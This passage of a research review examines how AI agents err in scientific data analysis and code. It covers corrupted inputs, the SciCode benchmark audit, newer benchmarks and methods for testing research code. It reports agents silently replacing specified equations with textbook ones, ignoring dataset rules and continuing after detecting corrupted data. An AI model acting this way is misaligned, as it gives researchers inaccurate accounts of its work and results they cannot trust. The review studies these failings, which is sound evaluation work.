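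Each dataset required about 26 rated decisions, so the objection about extra steps applies here too. An agent that got each decision right 87 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 26 right in only 3 per cent of its attempts, even on clean data. The scarcity of flawless conversions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of messy data.

A clean comparison would need the same recordings in a tidy, fully documented form, which Zhang and Branson do not have. The closest substitute is to compare their datasets with each other, since some came from large consortia or in a standard format called Neurodata Without Borders, and others were in a laboratory's own files. The agents did not clearly do better on the more carefully prepared datasets, but with only eight datasets, all from different experiments, a real advantage could easily have been missed.

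Standard formats may also make data easier to load without making it easier to interpret. An agent can load a column correctly and still not know that +1 means left. Agents often ignored the installed official software for reading these archives and worked on the raw files instead. Zhang and Branson then required them to use the software on four of the datasets, and this made no significant difference. Validated tools helped much more in hydrology, probably because they carry out the scientific calculation, including the weights, while the neuroscience software mainly loads the data.

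Newer models made fewer bad decisions. With revised instructions, Opus 5 averaged 91 per cent when graded by other agents that had the reference solutions. But the researchers had revised the instructions after seeing what went wrong on these same datasets, so the score may be lower on new ones. When they repeated the automatic checks with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, 11 of 48 runs passed them all, the same as before.

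Asking a second agent to check the work is not yet a good safeguard. Without a reference solution, Claude spotted 28 per cent of the bad decisions and Codex 56 per cent, and about two-thirds of the decisions they flagged were acceptable to the human rater.

### Corrupted files and decoys

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deliberately damaged data. It began with ten common bioinformatics tasks, such as finding the mutation behind a family's inherited disease. With intact files, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step of every task and GPT-5.2 completed 92.5 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the grader was another language model told to put completion ahead of correct results.

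The researchers then corrupted an input file in each of the ten tasks and read the logs to see what the agent did. It noticed the damage in seven, including all six in which they had replaced about 90 per cent of the letters in the genetic sequences with N, for "unknown", and set every quality score to zero. The other four files were damaged in different ways that left them looking normal at first sight, and the agent noticed the damage in one.

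One corrupted file was a table of gene activity in single cells, in which every entry had become 777. The agent recognised that the data was corrupt and stopped, as it should. In the cystic fibrosis task, the researchers had scrambled the metadata so that it contradicted the instructions, but the agent carried on and produced incorrect results. GPT-5.2 had named the same mutation in all four of its runs with intact files, so the scrambled metadata is the likely cause of the failure.

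The agent often carried on after noticing the damage. In three tasks it reported the corruption, then tried another analysis or downloaded replacement data. In a fourth it continued until a program failed. Some models did much the same with the impossible engineering problems.

Fa and colleagues suggest that a human practitioner would typically spot the less obvious damage, but they didn't test this on people. Their claim is easy to believe for scrambled metadata. In another task, however, the damage was 1,600 extra letters scattered through bacterial genomes, which many people would surely miss too.

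The decoys were files that did not belong in the analysis. The agent ignored them in eight tasks and used them in two. In one of those two, it loaded every file with a certain name ending, which added the gut bacterium *E. coli* to a comparison of four genomes from a different group of bacteria. In the other, it used a virus database to identify bacteria.

Scores on intact and corrupted files can't be compared directly, because an agent should finish the task on intact files but stop on corrupted ones. An agent that refused every task would score perfectly on corrupted files, but the high completion rates on intact files rule that out here. Those rates also make *BioAgent Bench* the closest of these studies to a paired comparison, although it ran each corrupted task only once.

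They did compare one change directly with the original runs, but it was to the instructions, not the data. They put between 800 and 1,900 words of irrelevant background before each task, and completion fell by an average of 28 percentage points. It fell by 100 points on three tasks and rose by 75 on one. Irrelevant text can hardly have helped that much, so a good part of these changes must come from ordinary variation between runs.

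### Errors that come and go

The same agent can make different mistakes on the same data. In Zhang and Branson's study, the ratings of more than 20 per cent of decisions changed by at least one grade on a five-grade scale across an agent's three attempts. About 5 per cent changed by three grades, for example from a match with the reference to plainly wrong. When filtering neurons, Codex used a different rule in each of its three runs and kept 7, 9 and 2.5 per cent of them. The last rule removed the main visual area, although the study was about vision.

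Results also varied between runs on undamaged files. Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on nine of the tasks and measured the overlap between its answers, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The overlap was 1 for the cystic fibrosis task and for counting gene transcripts, 0.11 for the single-cell task, and 0 for finding mutations that bacteria had acquired as they evolved. Biologists can reasonably choose different statistical methods for some of these tasks, so a low overlap does not always mean an error, but a researcher who runs the agent once can't know how much the answer depends on chance.

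Results vary less between runs on simpler tasks, at least with a good model. Khurana put 100 questions about small database tables to the same system three times. The outcome changed on seven questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21 with GPT-4o and 22 with DeepSeek-3.2. These tasks were different from the scientific ones, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Repeating an analysis is an easy way to find unstable decisions. If three runs keep three different sets of neurons, someone needs to decide which neurons belong. But runs can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a mistaken assumption. Claude reversed left and right in all three runs, and both agents split the recording sessions every time.

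### What data publishers can do

To remove some of the guesswork, Zhang and Branson recommend above all that publishers include working code that loads and analyses the data, since an agent can run it and see how the authors used each variable. They also advise clear names and ready-made versions of the variables most people will want. A name like "instructed side" instead of "R" would probably have prevented four of the errors in the table.

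Their last suggestion is to publish the expected size of the dataset and other figures to check against. These would expose a conversion that had lost 90 per cent of the neurons or counted too many sessions, but not one that had reversed the labels, because the totals would stay the same. To catch reversed labels, a publisher would have to supply a few worked examples, such as a trial in which the mouse is known to have turned left.

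The dataset's guide gave instructions for dropped frames, but two runs out of six did something else. Better documents won't help an agent that doesn't follow them, so Kuznetsov and colleagues want publishers to put the rules in a form that software can enforce. Their sample entry for an ocean temperature dataset requires the cell areas and the ocean mask for any spatial average, and names the file that contains the areas. A checking program could then block an unweighted average before it runs.

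Files can already carry much of this documentation. The CF Conventions let a file point to its cell areas, but archives fill in those fields unevenly, and the main international collection of climate model results lacks the areas for some experiments. Writing the remaining documentation takes skill. For one archive, researchers had to rewrite 1,768 terse descriptions of variables, experiments and models in plain language, and sometimes had to infer the original meaning.

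It is not yet known whether such rules reduce errors. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose to test this by giving the same agent the same tasks with ordinary and enriched versions of a dataset, then counting the silent errors in each. The experiment would also provide the comparison that research on scientific files has so far lacked, because the two versions would contain identical numbers and differ only in the knowledge missing from the ordinary one.

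## Do low scores on scientific coding benchmarks come from the models or the benchmarks?

Low benchmark scores are an obvious reason to think that models write poor scientific code. In July 2026, the best public models scored about 60 per cent on SciCode, a widely used set of research coding problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol only tied with the older GPT-5.5, as Hu, Deng and colleagues point out in *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (2026). The argument from such scores has three premises:

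- Scientific coding benchmarks contain realistic research tasks.
- Models get low scores on these tasks.
- A low score means that the models' code is wrong.

A benchmark's grader can reject a correct program, and if this happens often enough, even excellent models will get low scores. People who conclude from low scores that models are weak at realistic scientific code are assuming that the low-scoring code is wrong. They rarely defend this assumption, because it seems obvious.

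Supporting the complaint about messy data also requires evidence that the tasks are hard because of the mess, not because research problems need more theory and longer programs.

### How one bad test fails a whole problem

SciCode has 80 problems from research in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Fifteen are for practice and have published solutions, and the other 65 form the test. Each problem is a chain of subproblems, four or five on average. For each subproblem, the model completes a Python function, as in HumanEval, and the grader usually compares the function's output with a reference answer. The model may also receive an expert's written explanation of the theory.

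The subproblems build on each other, so a mistake in one reference answer can spread to the next. In problem 13, which simulates electromagnetic fields, the reference answer gives one field component the wrong symmetry. The next step's reference answer depends on that result, so it is wrong too.

A model gets credit for a problem only if it passes every subproblem. Suppose a problem has five subproblems, and one has a faulty test that rejects correct code. A model that solves all five will score 80 per cent on the subproblems and zero on the problem.

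### What the audit found

Hu and colleagues checked all 65 test problems. For each problem, an expert in the field ran the reference solution against its own tests, looked for errors and gaps, and corrected them. A second expert then tried to reproduce each defect and to find fault with the correction. The team found 263 defects and corrected 262. The remaining defect could not be corrected because problem 2, about focusing a laser beam, has no unique answer, so they dropped that problem.

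Of those, 192 could make the grader reject a correct program that followed the instructions. They affected 155 of the 287 subproblems and 58 of the 64 remaining problems. Another eight made a test too lenient, and the rest had no clear effect on scores. The main types were as follows.

| Type of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convention that the task never states | 77 | Which axis of a grid comes first |
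| Wrong formula, label or reference answer | 33 | A minus sign that should be a plus |
| Function description that doesn't match the code | 29 | A return value with the wrong name |
| Test that depends on particular random numbers | 22 | An exact energy after one random step |
| Missing text or numbers | 20 | A formula without its coefficients |
| Tolerance that is too tight | 13 | A test that demands identical rounding errors |
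| Instructions that contradict the reference answer | 9 | A filter with the wrong cut-off |

Problem 74 is an example of an unstated convention. The task is to write a matrix A as the product of two simpler matrices, Q and R, where R has only zeros below its diagonal. Householder's method does this one column at a time, using reflections to turn the numbers below the diagonal into zeros. The last column of a square matrix has no numbers below the diagonal, so a program can stop there or apply one more reflection, which flips the sign of Q's last column and of R's last diagonal entry. The two changes cancel in the product, just as 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) both give 6. Both answers are correct, but the grader accepted only the one with the extra reflection, which the task didn't mention.

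In problem 8, the instructions are clear but the reference answer contradicts them. The program has to filter an image by removing its low spatial frequencies, up to and including a given cut-off. The reference program used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", so it kept the cut-off frequency. A program that followed the instructions differed from the reference at about 0.45 per cent of the pixels and failed.

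A program could also fail because it was more accurate than the reference program. Problem 57 asks for the energy levels of a quantum oscillator, the lowest of which is exactly 1 in the problem's units. The reference program tries a series of energies and stops at the first one past the true level, which gives 1.0289. A program that refined this estimate towards 1 was marked wrong.

A gap in a problem statement can cause a program to fail even when an expert could roughly fill it in. Three semiconductor problems give the charge of an electron as "× 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs", with the number in front missing. Any physicist knows that the number is about 1.6, but the missing value was 1.6 in two of the problems and 1.602 in the third. A program that uses the wrong rounding can miss a tight tolerance.

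A model can still pass a defective problem if it happens to choose the same convention as the reference. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro solved 17 of the 64 original problems, although only six were free of defects that could reject correct code.

Hu and colleagues judged that only someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics could recognise 150 of the 192 defects, so ordinary proofreading would have missed most of them. This may be why the defects remained for two years in a benchmark that scientists had curated and that the UK AI Security Institute includes in its evaluation suite.

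### The same models on the corrected problems

The researchers then ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions of the 64 problems, using the same procedure and providing the background texts. These are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Subproblems, original (%) | Subproblems, corrected (%) | Problems, original (%) | Problems, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2 | 98.3 | 23.4 | 92.2 |
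| GPT-5.5 | 55.7 | 95.1 | 20.3 | 90.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2 | 89.5 | 23.4 | 81.2 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9 | 89.9 | 26.6 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0 | 92.3 | 25.0 | 78.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2 | 84.3 | 15.6 | 70.3 |

Across all twelve models, scores rose from 45–60 per cent to 84–98 per cent on subproblems and from 9–27 per cent to 69–92 per cent on whole problems. Because the models were the same, their low scores on the original benchmark were mostly not due to poor scientific coding.

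The defects also hid differences between models. GPT-5.5 solved two more of the original problems than a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but eight more of the corrected ones. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth after the corrections. But most of the scores come from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

The corrections changed both the tests and the instructions. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues reran the programs that models had written for the original benchmark against the corrected tests. GPT-5.5's programs passed 160 of the 287 subproblems under the original tests and 200 under the corrected ones. When GPT-5.5 wrote new programs from the corrected instructions, it passed 273. Correcting the tests alone therefore accounts for 40 of the 113 subproblems it gained, or 35 per cent. For the other three models with comparable figures, the share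 was between 20 and 27 per cent.

This part of the gain can't come from easier instructions, because the programs didn't change. It also underestimates how many correct programs the original benchmark rejected. In many subproblems the corrected tests still accept only one convention, so an old program that made a different but legitimate choice still fails. The corrections changed the required inputs or outputs of 16 subproblems, and some old programs failed for that reason alone.

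The rest of the gain came only after the models read the corrected instructions. Part of it comes from removing unfair failures, but some models may also have benefited from extra help or had better luck on the second attempt. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Did the corrections make the problems more like textbook cases?

The corrections completed SciCode's problem statements and replaced some of its inputs, which made the benchmark more like a set of textbook problems. Someone who believes that models fail on messy problems could object that high scores on the corrected version don't show that models can handle them.

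Hu and colleagues answer that they added only what a problem needs to have a definite answer, and that the science is as hard as before. They also made eight lenient tests stricter. Before the change, a program could pass one of these tests by returning any energy for a hydrogen atom, as long as its first result had the right angular momentum.

Their answer is convincing for most of the corrections. A model couldn't use scientific judgement to work out which sign the grader accepted in problem 74, and a researcher could use either. It is also unrealistic to reject an energy of 1 because the reference program stopped at 1.0289. These failures resemble those in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, where models broke rules they hadn't been given, but SciCode's hidden rules are often much more arbitrary.

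The answer is weaker where the researchers replaced an awkward input. Problem 24 is about Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, and its starting values jump at x = 0. On the original grids, one of the calculation points fell exactly on the jump, and the reference answer took the value from the wrong side. The instructions defined the value at that point, so the researchers could have kept the grids and corrected the reference answer, but they chose new grids with no point on the jump. A program that handles the jump incorrectly can now pass, even though this is the sort of boundary where models should fail if the complaint is right.

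Other replacements have a similar effect. In problem 16, a method for finding certain properties of a matrix divided zero by zero when the matrix was almost diagonal. The researchers made the matrix less extreme, so a program no longer has to guard against that division. But the new test is stricter in another respect, because a program could pass the old one by merely sorting the diagonal entries. In problem 60, they dropped the two densest fluids because the reference simulation had been too short to give a stable answer for them. A longer one might have preserved those cases.

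The replacement in problem 18 is easier to defend. The original test supplied a single weight of zero to a function that needs 28 weights, and the stored answer contained two numbers although the function should return one. The task didn't specify how to handle such input, so a program could have passed only by accident.

Most of the 262 corrections to SciCode concern wording, reference answers and tolerances, so changes to awkward inputs are unlikely to explain much of the gain in scores. But those changes make the corrected benchmark a poor test of how models handle jumps, divisions by zero and other extreme conditions. Neither version scores missing values or irregular input separately, so low scores on the original were never direct evidence that models fail more on messy data.

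The audit is limited because all the reviewers helped write the paper, and the second reviewer checked the first one's findings instead of searching for defects independently. The full record of changes is public, so other experts can dispute individual corrections.

### What the best models still get wrong

Models score lower on the corrected problems when they don't receive the background texts. Hu and colleagues consider this SciCode's most realistic setting because the model has to supply the theory itself.

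| Model | Subproblems solved without background (%) | Points lost | Problems solved without background (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 12.5 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5 | 16.7 | 51.6 | 35.9 |

To find out what the background had contributed, the researchers examined 31 subproblems that at least two of these models solved only with its help. Several failures came from long derivations. In Problem 32, the program has to calculate how tiny particles vibrate when beams of light hold them in place. Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the light trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 ignored how the particles change each other's frequencies.

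Other failures came from a single wrong fact or a slip in the code. In problem 69, the models used k as the change in momentum when light with momentum k bounces straight back. The correct change is 2k, because the light loses all its forward momentum and gains as much in the opposite direction. In problem 79, the models used the right method for simulating moving atoms but made mistakes in carrying it out, such as halving a time step that was already a half-step.

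The errors on Problem 54 are the closest to those in AtmosCoder-Bench, where models used a standard method even though the stated conditions ruled it out. The task is to write a finite element program for a substance carried along by a fast flow. The problem gives an unusual version of the equations, but without the background, all three models replaced it with the textbook version without saying so. When the background repeated the equations at the relevant step, the models used the right ones, so they were evidently able to implement the unusual version.

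This example is less clear-cut than it seems, because problem 54 also needed eight corrections. The original instructions gave the usual formula for one coefficient, but the reference program used a fixed number. Some of the differences from the textbook may therefore have started as mistakes in the benchmark. A single problem also shows only that leading models can make this error, not how often they do.

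The drop in scores may also include some unfair failures. Problem 22 requires a particular scaling of a family of mathematical functions. A program that uses the standard version from SciPy, a scientific library for Python, passes only one test in seven. According to the audit log, the researchers stated the required scaling in the background text, so a model that doesn't receive that text may have to guess which scaling to use.

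Even so, most of the diagnosed failures are real mistakes in physics or programming. The models struggled to work out theory they hadn't been given, which is a serious weakness in a research assistant, although a scientist who knows the theory can put it in the request. None of the examples involves missing values, masks or irregular files.

### Benchmarks closer to working research

Even a well-graded benchmark may be too tidy to represent research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) warns that benchmarks built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments, and it introduces a set of 100 tasks on raw laboratory data. Coding benchmarks built from working software and real projects include *AInsteinBench* (2025), SciCodePile (Sun, Fan and colleagues, *SCICODEPILE*, 2026) and Terminal-Bench-Science.

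| Benchmark | What it contains | How it scores missing or irregular data | Checks on the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AInsteinBench* | Bugs to fix and modules to rebuild in six scientific programs | The headline score combines all difficulty levels | Experts recruited by the developers checked the tasks |
| SciCodePile | 200 Python functions from public scientific software | One pass rate covers all tasks | Two reviewers examined 40 tasks in detail |
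| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research tasks from scientists in many fields | One success rate covers all tasks | Scientific and technical reviewers checked each task before release |

None of these headline scores separates the effect of missing or irregular data from that of other difficulties. The checks were also done while each benchmark was being built, and they are not equivalent to the later audit of SciCode, in which experts re-examined every problem and its answers.

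#### Repairing scientific software

*AInsteinBench*, from ByteDance and Princeton University, takes its tasks from software for quantum chemistry, quantum computing, molecular simulation, fluid dynamics, astrophysics and the analysis of chemical structures. In most tasks taken from the software's history, an agent receives a description of a real bug and the code from before the repair, and must fix the bug so that the program passes the tests the maintainers added. In other tasks, the agent must rebuild a part that was removed from a working program.

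The bugs include unstable calculations, methods that never settle on an answer, and results that violate conservation laws. These are realistic problems at the limits of a numerical method, but they differ from problems with messy data, such as blank cells or undocumented file formats. The developers report that agents can fix isolated bugs but struggle to preserve scientific rules and coordinate changes across several files.

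Descriptions of new features also often left out the names and inputs of the functions that the tests would call, so the agent would have had to guess these hidden requirements. The developers added them to the tasks before release. SciCode's auditors had to make similar additions after that benchmark was already in wide use.

Each reference repair had to make failing tests pass, and the software's maintainers had accepted it, which is good evidence that it works. But the tests might still reject a different repair that works equally well. In Jiang and colleagues' study of general software, some reasonable repairs failed for this reason, and scientific software could have the same problem.

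#### A 12 per cent score that means little

SciCodePile has the lowest top score of the three, but the score is weak evidence about current models. Sun and colleagues selected Python functions from 37,737 public software projects, choosing ones that could run on their own. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the tests, with an average of 7.3 checks per task, and replaced outside libraries with simplified stand-ins to make the tasks easy to run. The tasks therefore come from real scientific software, but the models don't have to use that software or its data.

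The best of 15 models, GPT-5.4-mini, solved 12.3 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt. The 15 included none of the strongest models of 2026, but several from 2023 and 2024, some of which were never trained to follow instructions and can only continue a piece of code.

Extra attempts hardly helped. If every task had the same 12.3 per cent chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would solve

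1 − (1 − 0.123)⁵ = 0.48,

or 48 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 15.5 per cent. Its failures were concentrated on the same tasks, either because those tasks were too hard for it or because their tests required something that the description didn't contain.

A training experiment gives further reason to doubt that the low scores measure scientific skill. Sun and colleagues trained a model with only half a billion parameters on instructions and solutions from their collection. Its score rose from 1.9 to 9.1 per cent, higher than 13 of the 15 models in the main comparison. Such a small model is unlikely to have become better at science than those 13. It may have learned the style that the tests expect, or seen closely related code, because the benchmark and the training material came from the same pool of functions.

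In the detailed review, two people found that the tests for 34 of 40 tasks fully matched the descriptions. The other six had minor problems, such as a missing edge case or an overly lenient check, which suggests that some wrong programs could pass. But the reviewers' stated criteria were whether the tests covered the description, accepted the reference program and ran without trouble. They didn't include whether the tests would reject a correct program written differently, which was the main problem with SciCode.

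Sun and colleagues also classify some failures as "missing fields", meaning that the model left out parts of its answer, not that data was missing.

#### From 30 to 75 per cent in three months

Terminal-Bench-Science, led by researchers at Stanford University, is the closest of the three to the work scientists might give an agent. Researchers propose tasks from their own projects. The agent has to produce a finished result, such as an analysis, simulation or proof, and a set of tests checks it. In one task, the agent classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using a season of satellite images and an expert's written rules. In another, it has to locate a real crack from measurements and a computer model of the damaged part.

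The first release, in August 2026, contained 70 tasks chosen from 920 proposals. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 30.0 per cent of its attempts, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4 per cent. The scores were low partly because reviewers rejected any task that leading models could already solve easily. A benchmark built this way can be used to measure progress, but its first scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on a typical research task.

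The scores rose quickly. By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1 per cent, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page. Two Anthropic models from November now lead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2, a version with restricted access.

The rise on SciCode came from a change in the benchmark, with the same models, but this one came from improvements in the models and the software around them. All the scores here are for version 0.1 of the benchmark. The tasks are public, so later models may also have seen some of them in training. Even so, by the autumn the August results were too out of date to show that agents couldn't do real scientific work.

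The way a company runs a test can also change the score considerably. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40 per cent on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 52.6 per cent in Anthropic's results. Opus 5.5 scored higher on the leaderboard (63.3 per cent) than in Anthropic's results (58.7 per cent). Gaps of this size could easily change the order of the leading models.

The organisers tried to prevent the kinds of defects that affected SciCode. A senior reviewer checks whether the instructions match the tests and whether they leave out necessary rules or impose needless ones. Trial runs confirm that the reference solution passes and that an agent can't easily cheat. The recent scores are further evidence that most of the tasks are sound, because if Fable 5.2 really solves about three-quarters of them, faulty tests can explain its failures on at most the remaining quarter.

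The overall score still can't show how well a model handles messy data. Some tasks use field measurements or medical images, but 17 of the 70 are in mathematics, and three of those require formal proofs, which involve no data. A model could rank higher by getting better at mathematics without improving on real data.

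## Testing research code when the right answer is unknown

Benchmarks such as SciCode can grade a program because somebody has already solved the problem. Research code usually has no known answer to check against. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, lists it among the challenges that come from the nature of scientific software.

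Researchers can sometimes tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right answer. A researcher who doesn't know the mean temperature of an ocean still knows that it can't be −234.75 degrees. Such knowledge rarely proves a result right. Still, Raghavan and Mallick (2026) are too pessimistic when they describe, in *No Test Cases, No Problem*, a deadlock in which nobody can verify the code without the answer and anyone who has the answer has already solved the problem.

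According to *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025), ocean modellers rely heavily on reference solutions and regression tests. A regression test compares a program's output with output from an earlier version, so it detects changes in the results but misses mistakes that were there from the start.

### Four partial substitutes for the right answer

A property is a statement that must be true of every valid output. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent look for properties in 100 Python packages and test them on random inputs. One NumPy function draws random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values, so the agent could test that the output was never negative without knowing what any of the numbers should be. The output was sometimes negative because subtracting two nearly equal numbers had magnified a rounding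 error. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

A metamorphic test runs a program twice, on an original input and a changed one, and checks how the two outputs relate. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), so a programmer can test a sine function without knowing the sine of anything. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, give the general form:

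f(g(X)) = h(f(X)).

Here f is the program, X the input, g the change to the input and h the change that should follow in the output. If f computes the mean temperature and g converts every temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, h converts the mean in the same way.

A researcher can also compare the program with another that does the same calculation, as ocean modellers do with entire models. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat application that contained the same rule twice. One copy decided whether to show a button for removing another member, and the other carried out the removal. The copies disagreed about members of equal rank. The written requirements allow removal in that case, and an agent that had started from them proposed changing the incorrect copy, while an agent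 that had read only the code proposed changing the correct one.

Finally, some problems have special cases that a person can solve exactly on paper. The researcher runs the program on one of these and compares its output with the exact solution.

### Three tests for the ocean grid

The ocean grid from the start has valid sea temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees, a fill value of −999 and a land cell at 30. The table below shows each of the four programs' results on the original grid and on two altered versions.

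| What the program does | Original grid | Land cell changed from 30 to 60 | Equatorial cell split into two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all four cells | −234.75 | −227.25 | −183.8 |
| Drops the fill value | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Drops the land cell too | 15 | 15 | 16.7 |
| Also weights each cell by its area | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

A mean must lie between the smallest and largest valid values, here 10 and 20. Checking for this catches −234.75 but misses 20, which is exactly the upper limit. If the land cell had contained 36, the same program would have returned 22 and failed the check.

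A metamorphic test can change a land temperature and check that the ocean mean stays the same. The program that returned 20 fails this test because its result rises to 30.

Splitting a cell into two of half the area, both with the original temperature, must not change the mean either. The program without weights fails this test because its result moves from 15 to 16.7. The new result happens to be correct, since all three valid ocean cells have the same area after the split and a plain average works, but any change in the result is a failure.

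The split test is valid only for a program that receives the cell areas as input. A program that weights by the cosine of the latitude would give each half of the split cell full weight and return 18, even though its answer on the original grid was correct. The split makes the grid irregular, so the cosine is no longer proportional to the cell areas.

A program that returned the lowest ocean temperature, 10, instead of the mean would pass all three tests. A further test that warms the equatorial cell by one degree and checks that the program's answer rises would catch this error.

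### Why exact solutions can miss the messy boundary

People can usually find an exact solution only for simple, textbook problems. For example, four ocean cells of equal area with valid temperatures of 10, 12, 14 and 16 have a mean of exactly 13. This test has no fill value to drop, no land to exclude and no difference in area to correct for, so all four programs in the table return 13, and even the one that gave −234.75 passes. Fable 5.1's faulty finite element program passed its check against a known solution for much the same reason.

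A better choice of special case can help. If the temperature in every ocean cell is 10, the mean must be 10, whatever the land cells and fill values contain. This test catches the first two programs but not missing weights, because equal numbers have the same average under any weighting. To catch missing weights, the researcher can use a globe covered entirely by ocean, where the temperature at each latitude equals the cosine of that latitude. The true mean is π/4, or about 0.785, while an unweighted average on a fine regular grid gives about 0.637. But someone has to think of each difficulty before choosing a special case that contains it, and a model that didn't account for land cells in the program may not account for them in the test either.

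### How well models write properties

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares property-based tests with example-based tests, which pair a particular input with its expected output. It uses 16 HumanEval problems selected because their official solutions fail the longer HumanEval+ test suite. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test from the problem descriptions.

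| Tests | Faulty solutions caught, of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based | 11 | 68.75% |
| Example-based | 11 | 68.75% |
| Both together | 13 | 81.25% |

Property-based and example-based tests each caught two faulty solutions that the other missed. One problem asks for Fibonacci numbers, and its official solution is very slow for large inputs. The property-based tests went up to 100 and ran out of time, which counted as catching the fault, while the example-based tests stopped at 35. Another function, which returns one of two values depending on whether a number is prime, fails for zero and negative numbers. The example-based tests included some of these, but the property-based tests used only numbers from 1 upwards.

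Equal scores on only 16 problems don't show that the two methods are equally good. The researchers also removed wrong tests by hand before counting: 7 of the 146 property-based tests and 48 of the 468 example-based ones. A scientist with no reference answer would find it harder to tell a wrong test from a real bug. Property-based tests were wrong less often, about 5 per cent of the time against 10, and in research this may matter more than the identical detection rates.

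*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. Agents had to write property-based tests from the documentation, and a bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug in place and passed once it was removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most bugs, 83.4 per cent, and Opus 4.8 found 81.2 per cent. When the instructions only asked for a test that fails, Opus 4.8 found 39.3 per cent, because it tended to stop after exposing one bug. Telling it to use property-based tests and cover the whole documentation brought its score almost back to 81.2 per cent, so the low score was due more to the wording of the request than to the model's ability.

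In a sample of the bugs that agents missed with the full instructions, the usual cause was the choice of test inputs. In 31 per cent of these failures, the agent had set the test to discard the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31 per cent, it tested too narrow a range of values, as with the prime numbers. This is a serious weakness for messy data, because a test limited to plausible sea temperatures will never include −999.

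Shukla and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark, where it found 85 or 88 per cent of the bugs, depending on the procedure. Their agents had internet access and the libraries are public, so the figures may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

A property can also be false. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of their agent's bug reports and judged 56 per cent to be valid. In one case, they reported to developers that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies the same weakness in metamorphic tests, whose relations are often guesses. On the ocean grid, for instance, adding one degree to every temperature should raise the mean by one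 degree, but only if the test leaves the fill value of −999 unchanged. If the test turns it into −998, a correct program would fail because it would no longer recognise the fill value.

### Finding an input that breaks a program

Checking a relation between two runs removes the need to know the right output, but the tester still needs an input that exposes the mistake. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models find such inputs. It used 173 faulty programs that models had written for competition problems. Each program passed between 10 and 90 per cent of the official tests. A model received the problem and the faulty program, and had to supply an input and its correct output. The test counted only if a correct program passed it and the faulty program gave a different output.

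In one version of the task, the model was told that the program had a bug. In the other, it first had to decide whether there was one.

| Model | Valid input (%) | Input exposes the bug (%) | Output also correct (%) | Correct test without being told of a bug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 48.0 |
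| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.6 | 31.8 | 26.0 | 15.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 86.4 | 63.8 | 61.3 | 49.9 |

Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding an input that exposes the bug. Once a model had one, it gave the correct output about 96 per cent of the time. A metamorphic test removes only the need to predict the output, so it would help little on problems like these. It should help more in research, where a single run may simulate a year of weather and the output is probably much harder to predict.

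How well a model wrote programs was a poor predictor of how well it found bugs in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1 per cent of the problems itself and Opus 4.6 only 73.7 per cent, but Opus found more of the bugs. All 173 programs were faulty, so the last column doesn't show how often a model would report a bug in a correct one. These models date from early 2026 or before, and the companies have since released much stronger ones.

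Relying on a bad test can make a model worse at repairing code. The models repaired 47.6 per cent of programs on average when they knew only that a program was faulty, but 41.6 per cent when they had to write a test of their own first. Bansal and colleagues attribute this drop to tests that missed the bug and misdirected the repair. In cases with a good test, the model's own test made almost no difference to the repair rate.

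### Writing scientific code without test cases

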